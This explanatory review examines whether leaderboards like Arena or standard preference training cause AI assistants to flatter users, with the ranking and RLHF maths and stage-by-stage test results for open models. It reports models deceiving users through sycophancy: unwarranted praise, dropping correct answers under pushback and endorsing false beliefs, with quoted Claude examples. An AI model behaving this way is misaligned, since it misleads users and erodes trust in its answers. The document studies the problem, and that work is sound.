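# Do public leaderboards or preference training in general make AI assistants flatter their users?

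## The question and the four candidate causes

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini often praise, agree with and reassure their users more than is warranted. Researchers use the term sycophancy for the wider habit of telling users what they want to hear. One popular explanation is that public leaderboards cause it, above all Arena (earlier called Chatbot Arena, then LMArena), a website where visitors read two anonymous answers to the same prompt and vote for the better one. On this view, developers want a high rank and visitors enjoy approval, so developers end up releasing models that give it. The rival explanation is that the ordinary way of training an assistant would produce the same personality even without leaderboards.

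The remedy depends on whether assistants would flatter their users as much if no public ranking existed. If the leaderboard is the cause, Arena itself could fix much of the problem by changing how it counts votes. That change would make little difference if the cause is ordinary training.

### From raw text to a released assistant

A large language model, the kind of program behind these assistants, begins with pretraining, in which the developer trains it to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. The resulting model can continue a passage but does not dependably answer a question. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer then trains it to imitate example answers to example prompts. Preference training comes next and uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a judgment about which is better. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) describes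 this order as a near-standard that most modern models follow, though some developers add further stages, such as reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.

Preference training has two main methods. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer first trains a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people would pick. The assistant writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the developer adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and adjusts the assistant directly on the pairs of answers that people compared. In both methods, the comparisons show which answer people picked but not why. If raters pick the kinder of two equally correct answers slightly more often, training makes the assistant kinder without recording whether the user deserved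 it.

The candidate model still has to pass product testing. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which OpenAI published after withdrawing an overly flattering GPT-4o update, describes the last step as an A/B test. OpenAI gives the new version to a small number of users and looks at their thumbs up and thumbs down, their choices between side-by-side answers, and their usage. According to the same post, OpenAI trains on several reward signals at once, such as whether the answer is correct, whether it is safe, and whether users like it, and the relative weights of these signals shape the result. One signal can therefore push the model toward seeking approval while another limits that tendency.

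### From votes to a score

A visitor to Arena types a prompt, receives two answers marked A and B, and may keep chatting before voting for either answer, calling a tie or rejecting both. The platform picks the two models and reveals their names only after the vote, according to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026). The site opened in late April 2023. Its launch announcement, *Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Sheng and colleagues, 2023), ranked nine models on 4,700 votes, with the organisers' own model, Vicuna, at the top. By September 2025 the site had collected more than 3.5 million votes, according to *LMArena* (Zhang, 2025), a company profile from an investment firm's research arm.

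A plain share of wins would be unfair, since some models draw harder opponents. Arena instead fits a Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 for ranking competitors from paired contests. Each language model gets a single number for its strength. In the version that Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, set out, the probability that model A beats model B depends only on the gap between their strengths *a* and *b*:

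P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

The fitting procedure searches for the strengths that make the recorded votes as probable as possible, and it weights the votes so that frequently shown pairs do not dominate. A tie counts as half a win and half a loss, as LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) explains; LMSYS was the research group that ran the site. Arena publishes the strengths on the scale familiar from chess ratings, where, as *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) notes, a lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one. On that scale the formula becomes:

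P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

In the sample table in *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's announcement of its open-source ranking code, Gemini 2.5 Pro is first with 1124 points and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick is ninth with 1067. The 57-point gap gives Gemini an expected win rate of 1 / (1 + 10^(−57/400)), or about 0.58, so it should win roughly 58 votes in 100 against Maverick.

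The scores in the middle of that table are even closer. Fourth place leads tenth by 18 points, which by the same formula means it would be expected to win about 52.6% of votes between the two. If a change of manner won the tenth-place model three more votes in every hundred, it would catch up. The leaderboard explanation is therefore worth considering, because even a slight preference for flattery among voters could move a model up several places.

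Developers also use the Bradley-Terry formula to build reward models, which score answers instead of competitors, although *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) cautions that the method fits this use less straightforwardly. A developer with a reward model therefore has something like a private leaderboard, and preference training raises the assistant's score on it. The formula works the same way whether the comparisons come from visitors to a public website or from people paid by the hour.

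### What counts as flattery

Flattery here means unwarranted praise, warmth or validation directed at the user. Sycophancy also includes endorsing a user's false claims and abandoning a correct answer when the user objects. Researchers use the term "social sycophancy" for excessive affirmation of a user's actions, views or self-image, which they measure by comparing an assistant's answers with human answers to the same questions.

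*The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) collects definitions of sycophancy from five dictionaries, and all of them fit the narrow sense, centring on praise or flattery. Much of the research on language models has measured agreement instead because it is easier to score. The experimenter knows the right answer and counts how often the model abandons it. But measuring agreement is not a reliable substitute for measuring praise, since a model can correct a user's mistake while calling the user brilliant, or accept a false claim without praising the user at all. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) therefore treats sycophantic agreement and sycophantic praise as separate behaviours, and *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) warns that two models with the same overall sycophancy score may fail for different reasons.

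Praise is also hard to judge without knowing who is getting it. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, define the excess as the amount by which the praise in a response exceeds the praise that the situation warrants:

excess praise = max(0, praise given − praise warranted)

The amount of praise warranted rises with the quality of the user's contribution and falls with the ability expected of that user. A five-year-old who gets a sum right has earned a "Great job", but an engineer who does the same has not. When a user who was supposed to be a teacher wrote the empty sentence "The universe is the ground of a jumble of balance", Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 praised its "poetic, contemplative quality".

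By this measure, Sonnet 4.6 over-praised in 12.0% of all its responses, but in 41.9% of those about moral reasoning and 0.3% of those about chemistry. A test made up of chemistry questions would therefore have found almost no flattery. Existing measures of social sycophancy detect over-praise only moderately well. Given one response that human annotators had marked as over-praising and one that they had not, those measures would rank the pair correctly about 76% of the time, compared with 92% for the new measure.

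Warmth and formatting can also be confused with flattery. "I understand why you feel that way" is warm, and it may be the right response. Bullet points and longer answers also win votes, but they flatter nobody. Arena can estimate a score with the effects of length and formatting removed, an adjustment called style control. *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, by Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, introduced the original version, which adjusted for answer length, headers, bold text and lists. None of these features measures compliments, so proof that a model climbed the leaderboard on style doesn't prove that it climbed through flattery.

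### Four places the habit could come from

Leaderboard pressure is any effect that wanting a high public ranking has on how a developer trains, selects or releases a model. It is the most visible of the four candidate causes, since the rankings are public and companies boast about them.

Comparisons by hired raters are the oldest of the human sources, since AI companies paid for them before Arena opened. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) examined such comparisons from Anthropic, describing each pair of answers by 23 features to find which ones predicted the rater's choice. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the best predictors. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen, so agreement competes with other qualities and does not necessarily outweigh them.

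User signals are the feedback that a company collects inside its own product, such as thumbs, side-by-side choices and return visits. Users judge answers about their own poem or their own quarrel with a sister, so any flattery is addressed to them, whereas a hired rater often judges an answer to someone else's question. Arena visitors fall between the two. They write their own prompts, but the average conversation in the data of Chiang and colleagues lasted only 1.3 turns, so a vote there reflects a first impression, while a return visit reflects a judgment formed over a longer time.

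The last candidate cause is everything that happens before preference training. Yang and colleagues tested three families of open models whose developers had published a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model, after each stage of training. On three tests of sycophancy, the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) checkpoints scored at least 92% as high as the same models did after preference training. The models are small (3 to 8 billion parameters), and the tests measure agreement and validation but don't count praise separately. Even so, the result makes it less obvious that votes, of whatever kind, create the habit.

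### How a ranking could change a personality

A leaderboard can affect a model only through something a developer does. LMArena claimed in 2025 that its visitors' preferences had already changed how developers train models, which models they release and what they choose to improve next. The company has an interest in sounding influential, but its list is useful because it names three different routes, each of which needs its own evidence.

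Training on Arena data is the most direct candidate cause. Arena shares conversations with developers, and in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model several times on a fixed budget, raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70%. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test set that closely tracks the public ranking, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. Some of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on Arena, but the experiment was controlled and the effect was large. It shows that a developer can train a model for Arena's prompts and its visitors' tastes. The experiment did not measure flattery, and the gain could have come from other things that visitors like.

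A developer can also use the votes to choose among finished versions of a model, without changing its training. According to LMArena (2025), the site's rules allow a company to test several unreleased versions under anonymous labels and receive the results privately. LMArena's *The first Chatbot Arena Leaderboard (May 2023)* (2025) counted more than 300 evaluations of unreleased models by April 2025, and Singh and colleagues traced 27 private variants to Meta before Llama 4's release.

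Some of what a company gains this way is luck. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model and got scores of 1052 and 1069. Since the copies are identical, choosing the higher-scoring one doesn't change what users experience. But two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, and when versions differ in tone, choosing the higher-scoring one can also mean choosing its tone. The site marks a model's score as preliminary until the model has received enough new votes after its release. That rule corrects for luck, but not for voters preferring a version because it flatters them.

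The route through managers' goals is the vaguest. A company may reward its staff for a high Arena rank even if it never uses Arena data. Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets* reported on a December 2025 memo in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "we should be at the top of things like LM [A]rena". A goal like that could lead a team to produce flattery, better code or longer answers. The memo is evidence of pressure, but it doesn't show how that pressure affected the product.

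### Why the causes are hard to pull apart

The main difficulty is that hired raters, Arena visitors and product users all like approval, as people generally do. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which users rated sycophantic answers as higher in quality and were more willing to use the assistant again. If every source of feedback favours flattery, we can't tell from an assistant's flattery which source its developer used.

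The lean toward agreeable answers varies between datasets, though. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) had a language model grade how agreeable each answer was in three collections of human comparisons. They subtracted the share of pairs in which the less agreeable answer was preferred from the share in which the more agreeable one was. The difference was 10.6 percentage points among Anthropic's hired raters and 8.6 among Arena voters, but only 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset built with annotators in five countries to study differences in values.

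On those totals Arena looks no worse than ordinary paid rating, but it looks much worse where the user had made an unsound claim about a moral or personal matter. In those cases the margin was 23.4 points on Arena, 3.4 among the hired raters and slightly negative in Community Alignment. The sources share an overall preference for agreeableness, but who votes and under what instructions can change its strength a good deal. Agreeableness is different from praise, so these margins are only indirect evidence about flattery.

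One cause can also feed into another. OpenAI writes that the example answers it uses in supervised fine-tuning (SFT) come from humans "or existing models". If an existing model learned to flatter from Arena votes, and a developer trains the next model to imitate its answers, the flattery will appear at the SFT stage and seem to have started there. Preference training can also pass on flattery, even if nobody prefers it. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) started from the SFT checkpoint of Tülu 3, an open model. The developers' own preference training had slightly lowered the checkpoint's sycophancy. Training it instead on pairs in which a stronger model supplied the preferred answer and a weaker one the rejected answer more than doubled its sycophancy. The paper's explanation is that the stronger model was probably sycophantic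 itself. A company that never considered Arena could therefore inherit its voters' preferences by training on another model's answers.

The answer also depends on the kind of cause. A necessary cause is one without which the flattery would not occur, a sufficient cause would produce it alone, and an amplifier adds to flattery that other causes already produce. One flattering assistant from before late April 2023 is enough to show that Arena is not necessary, but it leaves open whether Arena later made flattery worse. If rater comparisons and leaderboard pressure would each, alone, push a model to the same high level of flattery, abolishing the leaderboard would change nothing, and an observer might wrongly conclude that it had never had any effect.

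If Arena closed tomorrow, developers would still care what people like. They would probably rely more on their own users' clicks, which could be better or worse. The useful comparison is therefore between assistants built with Arena and assistants built with whatever would replace it.

The four causes do make different predictions, at least when each acts mostly alone.

| Candidate cause | Timing | Differences between versions | Differences between companies |
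|---|---|---|---|
| Leaderboard pressure | Flattery rises after April 2023, as rankings gain commercial weight | Versions tuned for Arena, or chosen by Arena score, flatter more than their siblings | More flattery where a company works harder for its rank |
| Hired raters | Flattery appears with the first preference-trained assistants, before Arena | A jump between the SFT checkpoint and the preference-trained one | Levels follow the instructions given to raters, whatever the interest in rankings |
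| User signals and engagement metrics | Flattery rises once a product has many users and their feedback guides training or release | A jump when an update gives user feedback more weight | More flattery at companies with large consumer products |
| Earlier training stages | Flattery is present before any preference training | The SFT checkpoint flatters about as much as the finished model | Levels follow the training text and example answers, so models that share data resemble one another |

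## Sycophancy in assistants trained before leaderboards mattered

Arena opened in late April 2023, so it can't have caused sycophancy in any assistant trained before then. Its visitors also couldn't have influenced the comparisons that human raters made in 2022 for preference training. The relevant dates are those of the training and the data, which can be much earlier than the date of the paper that reports on them.

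### Opinion tests from 2022

In December 2022, Ethan Perez of Anthropic and his colleagues published *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*. In one group of tests, a user described himself as holding a particular view on politics, philosophy or language-processing research, then asked a multiple-choice question about it. A sycophantic model picks the answer that matches the user's view. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) recount that large pretrained models already did this and that RLHF neither increased nor removed the tendency.

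Neither leaderboards nor preference training can explain this finding. Arena did not exist yet, and a pretrained model has not learned from anyone's ratings. The agreement must have come from the text the model learned to continue, or from the way the test presented the conversation.

OpenAI's pretrained models, by contrast, did not clearly tend to agree with the user. In *openai base models are not sycophantic at any size*, a researcher who writes as nostalgebraist tested them on the same questions about language-processing research. A model that ignored the user's view would agree with it about half the time. davinci agreed 53.7% of the time and davinci-002 53.5%. With the prompt reworded at a reader's suggestion, the figures were 56.7% and 52.6%. Only models that OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions, such as text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, both from 2022, showed clear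 agreement.

Yao and colleagues, who later measured open models at each stage of training, attribute much of the wider disagreement to studies using one name for different behaviours. That can't explain why two groups got different results from the same questions, so the conflict over pretrained models remains. But the argument from timing doesn't depend on which stage of training was responsible, because both companies had trained sycophantic models before Arena opened.

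### Five assistants in 2023

These opinion tests were artificial, and agreeing with someone's politics differs from praising their poem. Anthropic's October 2023 paper, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, used more ordinary requests to test Anthropic's Claude 1.3 and Claude 2, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Meta's Llama 2.

The paper gives no training dates, so this section relies on release dates. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 were already out when Arena opened, although OpenAI updated both of its models in June 2023 and the researchers may have tested the newer versions. Claude 2 and Llama 2 came out in July 2023, when the site was less than three months old. Arena votes could in principle have influenced their training, but there was little time for that, and the companies had little commercial reason to chase a rank.

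One test comes close to measuring flattery. The researchers asked each assistant to comment on mathematical solutions, arguments and poems. They then repeated the request with an added sentence such as "I really like the argument" or "I wrote the poem", and GPT-4 judged which comment was more positive. Only the added sentence changed, so any consistent difference in tone had to come from it. The assistants regularly commented more warmly on work that the user liked or had written, and more coldly on work that the user disliked. Claude 2 said that an argument about why the sun looks white from space "rests on a flawed premise" when the user disliked it, but called it "a strong scientific argument" when the user liked it.

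The other tests measured agreement on matters of fact. When the user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. Even GPT-4, which did so least often of the five assistants, did so on 42%. When the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by as much as 27%, and Llama 2's fell the most. The assistants also went along with users who credited a famous poem to the wrong poet, even though they could all name the right one when asked directly.

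Developers have since replaced all five models several times, so these percentages are no guide to current assistants. But they show that assistants from three companies were already sycophantic when Arena was new or did not yet exist.

### What the raters rewarded

The rater comparisons that the Anthropic researchers analysed date from 2022, so they are free of any influence from Arena. After GPT-4 had labelled the features of 15,000 pairs of answers, the researchers fitted a logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome:

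P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + …))

Each φ is +1 if answer A has more of a feature, −1 if answer B has more, and 0 if they have equal amounts. Each α is that feature's fitted weight. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with a weighted sum of features in place of the difference in strength.

The regression predicted the rater's choice in 71.3% of held-out pairs. A 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data reached about 72%, so the short list of features captured nearly everything the larger model had learned to predict. No single feature moved a response's probability of winning by more than about six percentage points, from 50% to 56%. In some versions of the analysis, an authoritative tone mattered more than agreement with the user.

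Six points is more than it may sound, because a 56% win rate is a lead of about 42 points on Arena's scale. The regression shows that hired raters favoured agreement before Arena existed. It doesn't show how much they favoured compliments, because its list of features includes friendliness, empathy and politeness, but not praise.

A separate experiment tested whether Claude 2's reward model scored sycophantic answers above truthful ones. The researchers collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. The reward model scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that also explained why the user was wrong usually scored above the sycophantic answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time.

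Human judges showed a similar pattern. Five crowdworkers without internet access compared each sycophantic answer with an explained correction. They tended to choose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The sycophantic answers agreed with another user's mistaken belief, so the workers' errors show that people can fail to recognise a persuasive falsehood even when it doesn't flatter them. The test was also hard, because the researchers had picked each sycophantic answer as the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts.

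Optimizing for the preferences of raters and reward models had mixed effects on sycophancy, though it should increase sycophancy if those preferences lean toward agreement. In best-of-N sampling, a model writes N answers and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. As N rose from 1 to 32, Claude 2's reward model picked fewer answers that adopted the user's wrong suggestion or repeated the wrong poet's name. But during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, biased feedback and repetition of the wrong poet's name both increased. Some sycophancy was present before that stage, so pretraining and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) probably contributed too.

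The researchers also ran best-of-N with the same reward model, but placed a short exchange before each conversation in which the user asked for the truth and the assistant agreed to provide it. With that preface, the reward model consistently picked less sycophantic answers, so without it the model had been rewarding more sycophancy than necessary.

The best evidence for the argument from timing is in the paper's appendix. The researchers followed a 52-billion-parameter assistant that Perez and his colleagues had studied in 2022, months before Arena opened. During reinforcement learning, the assistant's feedback came to depend more on what the user liked, which is the behaviour closest to flattery. It also adopted the user's wrong answers more often, but there was no clear trend in how often it repeated a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. By contrast, the 2022 study found that RLHF left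 agreement with users' opinions roughly unchanged.

### How preference training enlarges a small bias

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) gives the conditions under which preference training increases or reduces a habit. It focuses on agreement with false beliefs, but its central result holds for any trait of an answer, including flattery.

They start from the usual goal of RLHF, which is to earn a high reward without moving too far from the starting model:

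maximise: average reward − (1/β) × distance from the starting model

The distance here is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The number β sets how hard training pushes toward reward. A larger β makes the distance matter less, so the model moves further. For a given prompt, the best possible solution multiplies the starting probability of each answer *y* by a factor that grows with its reward *r*:

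P_new(y) = P_start(y) × e^(β·r(y)) / Z

Z is the average of e^(β·r) under the starting model, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. Training in this idealised form only reweights the answers the starting model could already give, making those with a high reward more common and the rest less common.

Let *g* be 1 for a flattering answer and 0 for any other. The share of flattering answers after training is the average of g × e^(β·r) under the starting model, divided by Z. Subtracting the original share leaves

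change in flattery = Cov(g, e^(β·r)) / Z

where Cov is the covariance under the starting model, a measure of whether two quantities tend to be high together. When β is small, e^(β·r) is close to 1 + β·r, and the expression simplifies to

change in flattery ≈ β × Cov(g, r)

So for light training, flattery increases if flattering answers tend to earn more reward in the starting model, and decreases if they tend to earn less. Since *g* is only ever 0 or 1, the covariance has a simple form. Let *p* be the starting share of flattering answers and let Δ be the reward gap, the average reward of flattering answers minus the average reward of the others. Then Cov(g, r) = p(1 − p)Δ, and

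change in flattery ≈ β × p(1 − p) × Δ

Suppose that the starting model flatters in 40% of its answers, the reward gap is 0.5, and β is 1. Flattery then rises by about 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.12, to 52%. If every flattering answer earns exactly 0.5 more than every other answer, the full formula gives 52.4%, or 64% if β is doubled to 2. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 0.5 means that a flattering answer beats a plain one about 62% of the time. A modest preference among raters is therefore enough for training to move flattery from a minority of answers to a majority.

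The approximation can fail badly when rewards within a group vary. Suppose that all flattering answers earn 1, while 90% of the other answers earn 0 and the remaining 10%, which are outstanding, earn 5. The average gap is still 0.5, but the exponential gives so much weight to the outstanding answers that flattery falls from 40% to about 10% at β = 1. The result of strong training depends more on the highest-scoring answers than on the averages, so a developer who measures only the average gap can be wrong about whether training will increase or reduce flattery.

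Shapira and colleagues also traced the reward gap back to the human comparisons. Only pairs in which one answer flatters and the other doesn't can create a gap, and its direction depends on the flattering answer's average log-odds of winning across those pairs. Flattering answers can therefore win more than half of these comparisons without earning a higher reward on average. For example, if nine in ten flattering answers each beat a plain answer 60% of the time, and the tenth was so fawning that it won only 1% of the time, flattering answers would win 54% of comparisons overall. But their average log-odds would be slightly negative, so light training would reduce flattery.

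To test how often the reward gap favours agreement in practice, the researchers took factual questions in which a user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with public reward models trained on human comparisons. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. Best-of-N sampling increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the others, as the theory predicts.

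Corrections therefore scored higher on most prompts, even though each prompt put some pressure on the assistant to agree. The gaps may reflect style as well as agreement, because the researchers asked for support in the agreeing answers and did not control for length or warmth. But a gap that changes sign from one prompt to the next would help explain why Claude 2's reward model increased sycophancy in some tests and reduced it in others.

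### Whether Arena votes carry a larger reward gap

In the derivation, comparisons from hired raters, product users and Arena visitors all affect the model in the same way, through the size of the reward gap. A developer who trains on any source in which flattery wins will get more flattery, with or without a public ranking. As a source of training data, the leaderboard deserves special blame only if its votes have a larger gap than the data the developer would otherwise use.

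The formula also allows for the other candidate causes. Earlier training sets the starting share *p*, and if a model rarely flatters at that point, the later stages add little flattery. With the same gap of 0.5 and β of 1, a starting share of 5% rises only to about 8%. A company trying to climb a leaderboard might also raise β by training harder on comparisons it already had. Flattery would then increase even if Arena's votes were no more biased than the choices of the company's own raters.

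The same holds for choosing among finished models. If 40% of a company's private variants were flattering, and a flattering variant beat a plain one 62% of the time, a company that compared random pairs and released the winner would release a flattering model about 46% of the time.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared agreeableness in three datasets, and their results allow a rough estimate of the gaps. In many pairs the two answers were equally agreeable, and those pairs can't create a gap. The estimated gap in the table is the logarithm of the ratio of the "more agreeable" column to the "less agreeable" column. The final column applies that gap to a model that starts at 40%, with β at 1.

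| Source of comparisons | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Estimated gap | 40% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's hired raters | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 0.35 | 49% |
| Arena voters | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 0.36 | 49% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 0.10 | 42% |

On this estimate, Arena's voters and the raters Anthropic paid a year before the site opened favor agreeable answers about equally. The estimate is crude because it counts both warranted and unwarranted agreement. The two answers in an Arena pair also usually come from different models, so an agreeable answer may win because a better model wrote it. The effect of tone on Arena votes needs to be measured separately.

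Arena also looks worse when the totals are broken down by the consequences of the user's claim. As these went from low to high, the margin in favour of agreeable answers rose from 7.8 to 16.3 percentage points among Arena voters but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 among Anthropic's hired raters. Together with Arena's wide margin on unsound moral and personal claims, this suggests that its voters reward agreement most where it can do the most harm.

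One possible reason, which Shapira and colleagues conjecture but do not test, is that comparisons produce more sycophancy when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. Someone with a mistaken belief will tend to prefer an answer that agrees with it, while an independent judge may not share the belief. Arena visitors vote on answers to their own prompts, but so do users who give companies a thumbs up or thumbs down. Even if the conjecture is right, replacing Arena votes with that feedback would not remove the problem.

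### A correction to the reward

If the reward gap drives the increase, a developer could subtract it. Shapira and colleagues propose a penalty on answers that agree with a user's false belief. In place of *r*, training would use

corrected reward = r − λ × A

where *A* is 1 if the answer agrees with the false belief and 0 if it doesn't. The penalty λ is just large enough to stop training from increasing the habit:

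λ = the larger of 0 and (1/β) × ln(m₁ / m₀)

Here m₁ is the average of e^(β·r) among the agreeing answers, and m₀ is the same average among the rest. In the worked example, where flattery replaces agreement and all answers within a group get the same reward, the formula gives a penalty of 0.5, which cancels the gap and keeps the share at 40%. If training would already reduce the habit, the penalty is zero.

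The researchers prove that, of all the models that agree with users no more often than the starting model, this penalty produces the one closest to what ordinary RLHF would have produced. The penalty changes only the balance between answers that agree and answers that correct the user. Within each group, training still makes higher-reward answers more likely relative to the others. Calculating the penalty separately for every prompt would take too much computation, so the researchers also derive a single penalty that keeps the average rate of agreement from rising across a whole set of prompts.

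The proof assumes a reward model trained on unlimited data and an optimiser that finds the exact solution, and developers have neither. The developer also has to know which prompts contain a false belief, and needs a detector that can tell when an answer endorses it. Both are difficult because users often imply their views, and an answer can support a view by what it leaves out. If the detector misses some kinds of agreement, the model may learn to agree in those ways to avoid the penalty.

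The paper leaves testing its penalty in practice to future work, but it cites a 2024 experiment in which Papadatos and Freedman reduced sycophancy in best-of-N sampling by subtracting a similar signal. A penalty for flattery would be harder to build, because its detector would have to estimate how much praise the user deserved.

Even a perfect detector would only keep flattery at its starting level. A model that flattered its users in 40% of its answers after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) would still do so in 40% after preference training.

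## Open models measured at each stage of training

Preference training raises or lowers the level of flattery set by earlier stages, so the starting level matters. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the intermediate versions needed to measure it. A few developers of open models do, so researchers can test the same model before and after each stage. These developers also publish much of their training data.

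These developers probably also had less at stake on Arena. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, made Tülu 3 and OLMo 3, and Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, made SmolLM3. The versions that researchers tested are small, so they had little chance of ranking near the top. If these models are sycophantic, it is unlikely to be because their own developers wanted a high rank.

### Scores before and after preference training

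Yang and colleagues gave three tests to every published checkpoint of these models. In the rebuttal test, a user insists on a wrong answer to a maths or medical question, sometimes with an invented citation. The score is the share of its correct answers that the model abandons. The opinion test reuses the 2022 questions from Perez and colleagues, and a model that ignored the user's view would score 50%. The social test measures how often a model comforts the user, avoids giving direct guidance, or accepts the user's framing of a problem without question.

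| Test | Model | Pretrained | After SFT | After preference training | Released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuttal | SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| Rebuttal | OLMo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Rebuttal | Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Opinion | SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Opinion | OLMo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Opinion | Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
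| Social | SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| Social | OLMo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| Social | Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Preference training raised the score in four of the nine rows, by 4.2 points on average. The score fell or stayed the same in the other five. Across all nine, it rose by about a quarter of a point on average.

SFT checkpoints score at least 92% as high as preference-trained ones, but this somewhat overstates how much of the lean toward the user's opinion comes from the earlier stages. The 92% comes from Tülu 3's opinion test, where the score rose from 84.8% at the SFT checkpoint to 92.0% after preference training. A model with no lean would score 50% on that test. Measured from 50%, the SFT checkpoint had 83% of the preference-trained model's lean.

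One part of the social test comes closer to measuring flattery than the totals do. It uses posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and the forum's readers had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong. Human replies comforted the poster 7% of the time. The pretrained models did so in 14 to 20% of their coherent answers, and the SFT checkpoints in 56 to 74% of theirs. Preference training then raised the rate by 13.6 points for OLMo 3 but lowered it by 9.7 for SmolLM3 and 4.5 for Tülu 3. Comfort is sometimes warranted. The largest increase came during SFT, when the developers trained the models to imitate example answers, before they used any comparisons.

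### Signs that later training still matters

OLMo 3 scored higher on all three tests after preference training, so three of the four increases come from one model. Its score on the opinion test rose another 11.7 points in the final stage, more than in SFT and preference training combined. On political questions, it rose from 75.2% to 93.0%.

In that final stage, a program normally checks whether each answer is right, so a ranking of what people like doesn't obviously explain the jump. The same kind of stage added only 1.5 points for Tülu 3. The Allen Institute released the prompts and rewards for this stage but not the answers, so outsiders can't see what kind of answer earned OLMo 3 rewards.

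The preference data also lean toward sycophancy by one measure. Yang and colleagues recorded a model's internal activity as it picked the option that agreed with the user, and again as it picked the other option. They averaged the difference over 450 questions to get a "sycophancy direction". They then ran training examples through the model and scored how far its activity lay along that direction, with zero set at the average for all the training data.

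In all three families, the chosen answers in the preference data scored 0.020 to 0.025 higher than the rejected ones. That difference is not trivial, since SFT data as a whole scored only 0.014 to 0.052. Preference training therefore rewards something that the models associate with agreement. The researchers still consider SFT the larger influence, because its examples score about as high on average and the models are trained on 7 to 43 times as many of them.

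The direction is only a rough measure, though. Artificially strengthening it raised a judge model's sycophancy rating (out of 100) from 23 to 50 for SmolLM3 and from 22 to 42 for Tülu 3, but barely changed the rating for OLMo 3. The highest-scoring data for OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 are maths word problems about invented people. In one, the answer explains how to work out the average weight of a farmer's cows and contains no praise. The direction may partly measure a friendly, story-like tone, so it is weak evidence about which data taught the models to flatter.

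### Deferring to a claim and yielding to an objection

Yao and colleagues tested 13 checkpoints from five families of open models and found two kinds of sycophancy with different origins. They used multiple-choice questions and read the probability that the model gave to each option. They compared how firmly a model held its answer with how far a user's suggestion moved it:

lead = log P(own answer) − log P(suggested answer)

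push = lead without the suggestion − lead with the suggestion

The model switches to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the original lead. A push of 2 changes the answer if the lead is 1, but not if it is 3. Training after pretraining multiplied the typical lead by two to twenty. A finished assistant can therefore change its answers less often than the pretrained model while giving the user's opinion just as much weight.

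All four pretrained models (Tülu 3 and Llama share one) already moved toward an option that someone in the prompt had endorsed. They also ranked sources in nearly the same order as the finished models. The researchers checked ten such rankings on each of four datasets, including whether a professor counts for more than an unreliable stranger. The pretrained and finished models agreed in 196 of 200 cases.

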